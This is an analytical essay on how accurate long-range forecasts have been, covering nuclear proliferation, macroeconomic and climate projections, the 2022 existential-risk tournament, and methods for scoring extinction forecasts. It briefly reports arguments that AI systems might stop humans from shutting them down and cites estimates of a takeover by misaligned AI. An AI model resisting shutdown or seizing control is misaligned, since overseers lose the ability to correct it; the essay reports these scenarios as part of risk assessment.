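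There were also only five positive outcomes, and they involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each counted in both 1988 and 1997. Pakistan also tested its weapons in response to India's tests. The statistical comparison of experts with non-experts treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, lists the forecasts by country. The experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea probabilities between 71% and 75%. But they also gave Iran 52%, higher than the non-experts' 46%, and Iran had not declared a weapon by 2022.

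The experts' scoring advantage would have been slightly larger if Iran had acquired a bomb. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then acquired bombs too, the advantage would have been smaller but would not have disappeared.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose questions about slow-moving events to give forecasters a fair chance, and call them "easy questions in a placid period of history". They describe a debate between sceptics, who think forecasting world politics many years ahead is futile, and "meliorists", who think it sometimes works. To make both sides commit to a specific position, they suggest that each bet on the size of the experts' advantage, measured in standard deviations. A sceptic might expect zero, give or take 0.1, and a meliorist 0.2, give or take 0.15.

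The observed advantage was 0.4 on nuclear weapons and about −0.08 on borders. If we treat the meliorist's and sceptic's bets as normal distributions, the nuclear result is about 800 times more likely under the meliorist's bet, and the border result is about six times more likely under the sceptic's. Data on three countries' weapons programmes can't justify odds of 800 to 1. The calculation also ignores the error in measuring the advantage, and Tetlock and colleagues made up the bets as an illustration after seeing the results. But a sceptic who would not be moved by an advantage of 0.4 should say how large an advantage would change their mind.

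### Growth, inflation and interest rates

Economic data go back much further, so researchers can test many more forecasts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) used 10 variables, including growth in GDP per person, inflation, population growth and interest rates. Each variable had data from 7 to 18 countries, for a total of 136 series covering roughly 150 years each.

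They fitted six statistical models to the first 48 years of each series and used them to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and did it again. For growth in GDP per person, they first used data from 1871–1918 to forecast average growth for 1919–1928, 1919–1943 and 1919–1968. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time.

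Three of the models are versions of one equation, in which x is the variable, m its long-run average and e a random shock:

xₜ − m = ρ(xₜ₋₁ − m) + eₜ

If ρ is 0, each year is independent of the one before. If ρ is between 0 and 1, a departure from the average fades over time, and economists call the model an AR(1). If ρ is 1, the effects of a shock never fade, and the model is a random walk. The other three models are designed to detect slow cycles in the data.

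The correct width of a forecast range depends heavily on how long shocks last. If one year's value is uncorrelated with the last (ρ = 0), good and bad years quickly cancel out, so the range for a long-run average is narrow. But high inflation tends to persist, with ρ typically about 0.62, which makes a correct 25-year range about twice as wide. For variables that tend to return to an average, the ranges that ignored persistence contained the true value only 42% of the time at 25 years and 27% at 50.

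The AR(1) model did much better on these variables. The random walk did best on variables that drift, such as interest rates and exchange rates. The table gives the median share of ranges that contained the true value, with the middle half of the results in brackets. The ideal share is 68%.

| Horizon | AR(1), variables that return to an average | Random walk, variables that drift |
|---|---|---|
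| 10 years | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West conclude that some models are reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but that none is at 50 years. A later version, Lunsford and West (2026), repeats the conclusions for 10 and 25 years.

The 50-year result is partly due to how hard such forecasts are to test. The 53 forecasts of GDP growth for each country overlap so much that at most two cover separate periods. Even if a model's 68% ranges were perfectly calibrated, there would be a 10% chance that both forecasts missed (0.32²) and a 46% chance that both were right (0.68²), so one country's record isn't enough to tell a good model from a bad one. Adding countries helps less than their number suggests, because they went through the same wars and depressions. The 150 years of data therefore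 haven't shown that anyone can forecast growth 50 years ahead, but they don't show that it's impossible.

Lunsford and West also made these forecasts after the fact, by running the models on past data. They used revised figures and knew roughly how the past century had gone when they chose which models to test. They did not test 90% or 95% ranges, because events in the tails of a distribution are so rare that they would have needed longer series. A ministry worried about a 3% chance of catastrophe is asking about those tails.

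A calibrated range can also be too wide to be much use. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of an earlier version of this work, gives a forecast of 1% for long-term interest rates, with a range from −1.7% to 3.7%. A finance minister judging whether a large public debt will be affordable would reach very different conclusions at the two ends of that range.

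### Global warming and the spread of the bomb

Climate scientists have one of the best long-range records. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with the warming observed up to 2017. Ten matched observations to within the 95% margin of uncertainty. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

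McKitrick (2020) explains in a commentary on the study that a climate projection has two parts. The first is how strongly the climate responds to a given change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. The second is how much forcing there will be, which depends on emissions, and therefore on population, economic growth and technology. The climate model supplies only the first. The assumed forcing was clearly too strong or too weak in eight of the 17 projections. When Hausfather and colleagues accounted for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

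The relevant score depends on the decision. The score for judging whether the physics was sound is 14 out of 17. A government deciding in 1988 how high to build its sea walls needed to know the actual temperature, so the score that mattered to it was 10 out of 17. Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers can't be expected to predict human behaviour. That's fair, but the government would still have had to guess how people would behave.

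Several early models, from the 1970s, also got the right answer partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. They made the climate too sensitive by leaving out the time the oceans take to absorb heat, and they made the forcing too low by leaving out every influence except carbon dioxide. Errors also partly cancelled in a 1996 sea-level forecast by the UN's climate panel. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the panel's report gave 8 centimetres as the most likely rise, and satellites have since measured 9. But the report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the rest by about 1.

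The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 separate successes and failures, because three came from a single paper and all covered the same few decades of warming. Still, the earliest modellers forecast from physical theory before most of the warming had happened, and a forecaster who assumed no change would have done far worse.

In 1963, President Kennedy projected that 25 or more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Sixty years later, nine had them. Replying to their commentators, Tetlock and colleagues discuss the argument that countries can't count on others to protect them, so those with the means will eventually build a bomb. They report that non-experts in their study gave higher probabilities than experts to most of the countries this argument singles out, such as Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The argument leads to figures like Kennedy's, but it overlooks domestic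 politics, sanctions and the threat of military force, all of which held countries back.

Kennedy's forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons was wrong, but it might still have been useful. Governments spent the following decades trying to stop the spread of these weapons, partly because they feared the outcome he described. If their efforts worked, his warning helped prevent that outcome. Forecasts of preventable dangers are therefore hard to score unless the forecaster also says what will happen if nobody acts.

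### Why some forecasts did better, and how AI compares

All the successes involved things that change slowly, but experts had no advantage in forecasting borders, which also change slowly. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues explain the difference using "causal regularity", an idea from Treisman, one of the commentators. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and someone who knows the subject can check for them. Borders move for many reasons that vary from place to place. The idea also fits the climate projections, where the response to forcing was much more regular than the emissions that drove it.

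A stable mechanism can partly make up for a lack of data. The climate modellers of 1970 had no record of successful projections to learn from, but they could use physics. Lunsford and West's models contain almost no economic theory and rely on long data series. They stop working at horizons so long that the data cover only one or two separate periods of that length. There is less evidence on whether feedback improves accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues expected forecasters to do better in fields where they can find out how accurate they were, but nobody in the study had seen the result of a 25-year forecast before making one.

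Trends in AI capability have some of these advantages. Computing power and investment are measurable, and Sarma and colleagues rated those trends in their RAND report as more robust than any particular date for AGI. If capability depended on computing power as regularly as temperature depends on forcing, forecasters might predict well what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. They might predict less well what AI will do in 2050, because that also depends on how much companies and governments decide to spend.

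Another advantage is that AI changes fast enough for forecasters to check many short-range forecasts within months and learn from the results, which climate modellers in the 1970s couldn't do.

But that speed also makes long-range forecasts harder. When something grows quickly, a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the result. Muehlhauser quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, which takes growth of 16.6% a year. At 12% a year, it would have grown only thirtyfold. Forecasters would have noticed an error of the same size in the growth of world population within a few years and changed their forecasts.

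Records of AI capability are also short. Lunsford and West used 48 years of data before making their first forecast and had another century of data to test it on. Broad tests of AI capability go back only a few years, and researchers have to replace them when systems get nearly everything right, so it is hard to follow one measure for long. We also do not know whether the mechanism is stable. For example, if AI systems take over much of AI research, the past relationship between spending and progress may no longer hold.

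The record in other fields offers some support for forecasting AI capability a few years ahead, and perhaps ten, if forecasters give a wide range and state their assumptions about spending. It offers much less support for forecasting the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because that isn't a slow-changing quantity with a long record of past data. Estimates of the risk of asteroid strikes and nuclear war can't make up for this, because they can't be checked against outcomes either.

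Even the dates forecast for AGI need more caution than the stated ranges suggest. The median expert's range of 2039 to 2065 was meant to have an even chance of containing the date, if agreement on AGI comes this century. But in another survey, AI researchers' median date had moved by 13 years since the previous round. Although the two surveys asked different questions, a ministry would be wise to treat a date outside the 2039 to 2065 range as more likely than not.

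## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament that produced the ministry's figures of 3% and 0.38% also made predictions about the next few years. Enough time has passed to check some of their short-term forecasts about AI. It is less clear what their accuracy on these implies about their forecasts for 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether those who were more accurate on short-range questions tended to hold a particular view on the long-range ones. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the forecasts on biological risk, the institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments,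 research labs and organisations working on existential risk. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, to people who had studied such risks, even informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks.

Participants worked through four stages. They first forecast alone and later joined teams, which discussed the questions and wrote up the best arguments for their median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The institute gave prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Some outcomes would not be known until 2100, too late to award prizes, so on questions about years after 2030 it rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say.

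Hadshar gives the final median forecasts for AI at three dates. As before, a catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
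| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', the smallest gap in the lower half of the table. The experts' estimate is about 37 times as high for 2050 and 200 times as high for 2030.

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses 163 participants' forecasts of extinction caused by AI, including those of experts in other fields, and expresses them as annual risks. The median is about 1% when converted back to a total risk by 2100. One in twenty participants gave less than about 0.0001%, and one in twenty gave more than 37%. Those figures leave out seven people who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters.

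In Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments, people with low estimates doubted that AI could kill everyone in remote places, or would try to, and expected humans to fight back. They also pointed out that earlier predictions of AGI had not come true. People with high estimates argued that AI systems might improve themselves quickly or act to stop humans from shutting them down, and that safety research was falling behind. The argument from failed AGI predictions is one of the few that events could test within three years.

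Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where the answer would never embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

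The tournament's format may have been partly to blame. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, recalled that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time the participant had forgotten the question. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

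More time might not have helped, though. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes a later study in which concerned and sceptical forecasters each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and still converged very little.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Three were about how well AI systems would do on the standard tests MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

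| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, and the full set of results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But progress in language models drove all four, so anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to miss on every question. If we treat the four as a single result, the ratio is between two and four to one, which is a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but not an overwhelming one.

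One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but the superforecasters also misjudged the inputs to AI. Astral Codex Ten notes that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while a leak put the cost of training GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, at $63 million. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the amount of computing a dollar could buy was soon outside their 90% range.

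Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than forecast. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did. Or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and AI happened to progress quickly. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

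Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly, where the trend continued. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. A ministry that wants to know what AI will be able to do in two years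 should therefore ask for the trend line as well as the experts' opinions, and ask the experts to explain any departure from it.

Short-range accuracy didn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe, though the institute had hoped it would. Among the tournament's participants, the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Members of the public who forecast more accurately did tend to give lower risks, but this could be because people who answer carelessly make poor forecasts and also pick high numbers for extinction. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3%, so people with very different forecasting skill can arrive at similar figures.

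The absence of a correlation is fairly weak evidence, because a study with 38 questions and participants of similar ability could easily have missed a modest link. The institute also found that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-range indicators. If people with opposite views of the long-term risk make much the same short-range forecasts, we can't find out who is right by scoring those forecasts.

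The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would be weak evidence that they forecast better.

### How forecasts have moved since 2022

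The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten reports that between the summer of 2022 and 2023, Metaculus users raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. The same proportional increase would have raised the superforecasters' estimate from 2.13% to about 5%. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

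AI researchers' median forecast of when advanced AI will arrive also moved 13 years earlier between surveys run by the research group AI Impacts. Nobody can yet check either date, and a large revision may be reasonable when the evidence changes. But a ministry that had planned around the old date would have had to redo its plan.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts whom it surveys roughly once a month. Repeated surveys make changes in forecasts easier to see and should eventually produce a longer record to score. The institute's 2026 survey may show one such change. In 2022 superforecasters were more doubtful than experts that AGI would arrive soon, but now their median date is slightly earlier than the experts'. The two surveys defined AGI differently and asked different people, so this may not be a real change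 of mind, but it is a reason not to assume that superforecasters are always the more sceptical group.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

A survey can misrepresent a profession even if everyone who replies is honest and well informed. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers receive a questionnaire about extinction, and 200 of them are seriously worried. If 40% of the worried researchers reply and only 10% of the others do, each group will send 80 replies. Half of the respondents will be worried, although only a fifth of the profession is. A larger survey would have the same problem, because sending out more questionnaires doesn't change how likely each group is to reply.

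The tournament probably had a bias of this kind. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it regard AI as a grave danger. Williams warns that the biological experts were not a representative sample, partly because the institute recruited people interested in existential risk. One reader of the results suggested that people who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open-minded, and may also be readier to accept unusual arguments.

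However, self-selection among the worried experts doesn't show that they are wrong. Some people go into AI safety because they found the arguments convincing, and leaving them out would bias a survey the other way. Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the name by answering short-range questions, and if the safe answer to those is usually that nothing dramatic will happen, the selection could favour people who give that answer too readily when a technology is changing fast.

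Forecasters with good records don't all give low estimates. Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. This figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38%, because it comes from only 13 people and a takeover need not mean extinction. But the difference in definition seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

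The wording of a question may affect forecasts as much as who answers it. In the public survey mentioned earlier, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds. The odds version also gave examples of very unlikely events, which may explain part of the difference.

Another question format may push estimates up. In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% among the possible outcomes of human-level AI, and the median answer for "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction was 5%. A researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would have had to enter 0.0001% and make the other answers add up to 99.9999%, which is much harder than entering 1% or 5%.

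Even forecasters used to probabilities give very different answers when the definition of advanced AI changes. The *Summary of posts* reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a later survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparable transformation of the world. They gave a 3.75% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, meaning AI in a world whose output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak. A minister who heard only the first figure would plan for advanced AI very differently from one who heard only the last.

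Changing the method had a similar effect. A model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power to train transformative AI. With the superforecasters' own forecasts of computing costs, spending and efficiency as inputs, the model implied about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, nine times the chance they gave when asked directly. If they accepted the model's other assumptions, at least one of their two sets of answers was wrong, though they may have had good reasons to reject the model.

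It is therefore hard to say in which direction the forecasts are biased. Selection among experts and questions that invite round percentages are reasons to think the estimates of catastrophe are too high, but McCluskey's account suggests that some may be too low. He says many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Decades of missed predictions made this a sensible reference class, but it led them to underestimate progress on the benchmarks.

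People also suspect that forecasters gave low figures because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Astral Codex Ten doubts this, since most of the money was for other things, such as good arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events that would come before a disaster.

Another possible bias could work in either direction. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Each person's answer about AI may therefore partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, rather than knowledge of AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. It would be a mistake for a ministry to correct for only one of these biases, say by marking down the experts' estimates.

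### From capability to catastrophe

Forecasts of what AI systems can do and what they cost to train have so far been checked against outcomes over about three years, but forecasts of how likely a catastrophe is once AI is much more capable have not.

Answers to the tournament's questions about disease suggest how different the two tasks are. Past epidemics implied a chance of roughly 20% to 24% that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. Both groups gave lower estimates, 8% for experts and 4% for superforecasters, mainly because medicine has improved. They also gave fairly similar answers on specific dangers such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. But for extinction from pathogens of any kind, the biological experts gave 1.01% and the superforecasters 0.012%, an 84-fold difference. Only seven of those experts answered,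 so the exact ratio is unreliable. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates of particular dangers, or that the experts had other dangers in mind.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress might explain only a small part of their disagreement with the experts about extinction risk. Astral Codex Ten interprets the tournament's answers as implying roughly an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. If extinction from AI requires AGI, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate implies a 0.475% risk once AGI arrives (0.38% ÷ 0.8). So even if the benchmark results convinced them that AGI was certain to arrive this century, their estimate would rise only to 0.475%, less than a sixth of the experts' 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, and high scores on a mathematics exam are weak evidence about that.

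This calculation assumes that AGI is equally risky whether it arrives early or late. Many people reject this because an early arrival leaves less time to make AI systems safe. The institute's median expert thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Anyone who agrees should raise their estimate, perhaps by a lot, after finding that they had underestimated progress. But a superforecaster who gave a low figure because AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands can accept the olympiad result and keep the same estimate.

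An expert who correctly predicted AI benchmark scores may still be wrong about whether AI systems will pursue dangerous goals, or whether governments and companies will stop them in time. Similarly, it was easier to predict which countries could build nuclear weapons than which would choose to, or how others would respond.

The ministry should therefore give the forecasting record different weight in different decisions. The superforecasters' misses are a good reason to plan for earlier dates than they gave in 2022 when deciding how soon the ministry needs staff who can test powerful AI systems. If it is choosing between 3% and 0.38% as the chance of extinction, the same misses justify only a modest move towards the higher figure, unless the ministry has separate reasons to think that faster progress makes AI much more dangerous.

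## Whether a forecast of extinction can be tested

Forecasters could find out that they had underestimated AI progress because their questions resolved within three years. If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, but the ministry could still check whether a forecaster gives sensible probabilities to other rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even such a check is impossible in practice. They think a forecaster could greatly exaggerate every rare danger without the track record ever showing it.

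Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always states an event's true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each must forecast roughly a hundred million events before F has a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and roughly a trillion for the Brier score.

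### Where the large numbers come from

G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On these events, G's expected score is worse by an amount proportional to ε under the logarithmic rule and to ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the gaps are on the order of ε² (0.0001) and ε³ (0.000001), respectively.

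Random variation in scores hides gaps this small unless the scores are averaged over many events. Scores on single events have a variance of very roughly 0.1, so an average over N events has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). For the standard deviation to be smaller than the gap, N has to grow in proportion to one over the gap squared, which is 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹².

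The gaps are about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε³/3 for the Brier score, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.039. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, each forecaster needs 2 × 1.645² × variance/gap² events, with the factor of 2 included because the two forecasters' scores vary independently. That gives about 2 billion events for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore, if anything, too optimistic on their own assumptions.

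But the assumptions make the test much harder than it has to be. If F and G forecast the same events, they give identical answers to 99 questions in 100 and get identical scores on them, so luck on those questions cancels out. A tester can therefore compare the forecasters using only the questions where they disagree, without knowing any true probabilities.

Suppose one of the remaining events has a true probability of p. If it doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about ε − p. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(ε/p). Averaged over values of p between 0 and ε, F's advantage is ε/4 and its variance is also about ε/4. The number of events needed is therefore

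N = 1.645² × (ε/4)/(ε/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε ≈ 1,100

For the Brier score, the average advantage is ε²/3 and the variance is about ε³/3, so N is 1.645² × 3/ε, or about 800.

| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same events, all probabilities | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same events, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

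These figures assume that total scores follow a normal distribution, which is only roughly true when about five of a thousand events happen, but the answer is still about a thousand.

The test needs even fewer events if they are almost impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of one forecaster who puts a risk at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the two forecasters disagree this way about 300 independent events, and none happens. The first gave that result a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and the second gave it almost 100%, so the evidence favours the second by 20 to 1. A single event that happened would favour the first by 10,000 to 1, and it would take about 900 more non-events to cancel that out.

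The ministry's two figures are closer together, but a test could also distinguish them. If a forecaster repeatedly assigns 3% to events that happen 0.38% of the time, it takes about 160 independent questions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a rival who says 0.38%. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that systematic exaggeration of rare events is undetectable. Someone would have to write the questions and wait for them to resolve, but a few hundred is a realistic number.

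### What the test would still leave open

The questions have to be independent. Three hundred questions about whether particular AI systems will cause a disaster this year might not be independent, just as the tournament's four AI results were not.

The tester could ask about bank failures, coups and earthquakes instead, but would then have to assume that skill at forecasting those carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, which few people would believe. A forecaster might also judge most rare events well and exaggerate only the danger from AI, and no number of questions about bank failures would reveal that. The test can therefore give the ministry a reason to distrust someone who inflates small probabilities in general, but it can't show that someone who passes is right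 about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because it severely penalizes forecasters for giving almost no chance to something that happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10%. Reporting the average, 3.4%, gives the best expected score, even though the middle value is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what we usually mean by someone's true belief. But a ministry needs the average to calculate an expected loss, so rewarding the average isn't really a fault in the scoring rule. The average does depend almost entirely on the 10%, though, which could be the value with the least evidence behind it.

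### Scoring forecasters against one another

The organisers of the 2022 tournament could not wait decades to award prizes, so on long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes such a scheme, in which the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast.

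It isn't obvious why rewarding forecasters for giving the same answer should produce accurate forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins the prize if everyone gives it. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their best strategy is to do the work too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

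Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. They answered ten questions about what quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices would be on 30 June, less than four weeks away. The researchers told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. They offered a second group the same prize for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and gave a third group prizes by lottery.

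On the main measure, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). On a second measure, based on each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). So reciprocal scoring kept most of the benefit of ordinary scoring, at least on questions about the same month.

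In a second study, two teams of a dozen accurate forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first as things stood and then if the government immediately adopted a given policy. Karger and colleagues report that the teams converged on policy recommendations that held up in hindsight. If people forecast deaths in a year when the government imposes a mask mandate, they may give a higher number simply because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Assuming that the policy starts immediately removes that problem. Questions like these could give the ministry an estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk, which is what it most lacks.

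For extinction, though, a serious objection is that forecasters may share the same errors. In the mathematical model behind the method, each forecaster sees the truth plus some random error of their own. If everyone's view also contains the same bias, they will still predict one another well and win their prizes, while a forecaster who corrects for the bias will lose money. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That's reasonable for elections or epidemics, where they earned those records, but superforecasters as a group underestimated AI progress.

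They also consider a case where one person has found useful information that the other team may lack. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person's discovery doesn't move a team's median unless the others accept it, and people who disagree about AI risk have mostly failed to persuade one another.

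Narayanan and Kapoor add that the 2022 tournament's medians are now public. A forecaster who has to guess what others will say about extinction can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust a little. Estimates in a future tournament might then converge without anyone having learned more about AI, and a ministry could mistake this for growing agreement about the risk.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that these methods would be very valuable even if they only modestly improved planning one to five years ahead. Reciprocal scoring is more plausibly useful for such planning than for choosing between two figures for 2100.

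### A search for questions that would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has also looked for events in the next few years that would change people's estimates for 2100. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

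A group worried about AI and a group of sceptics forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some accounts of the study give the starting figures and others the final ones.

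The debate accounted for little of even that small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of agreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

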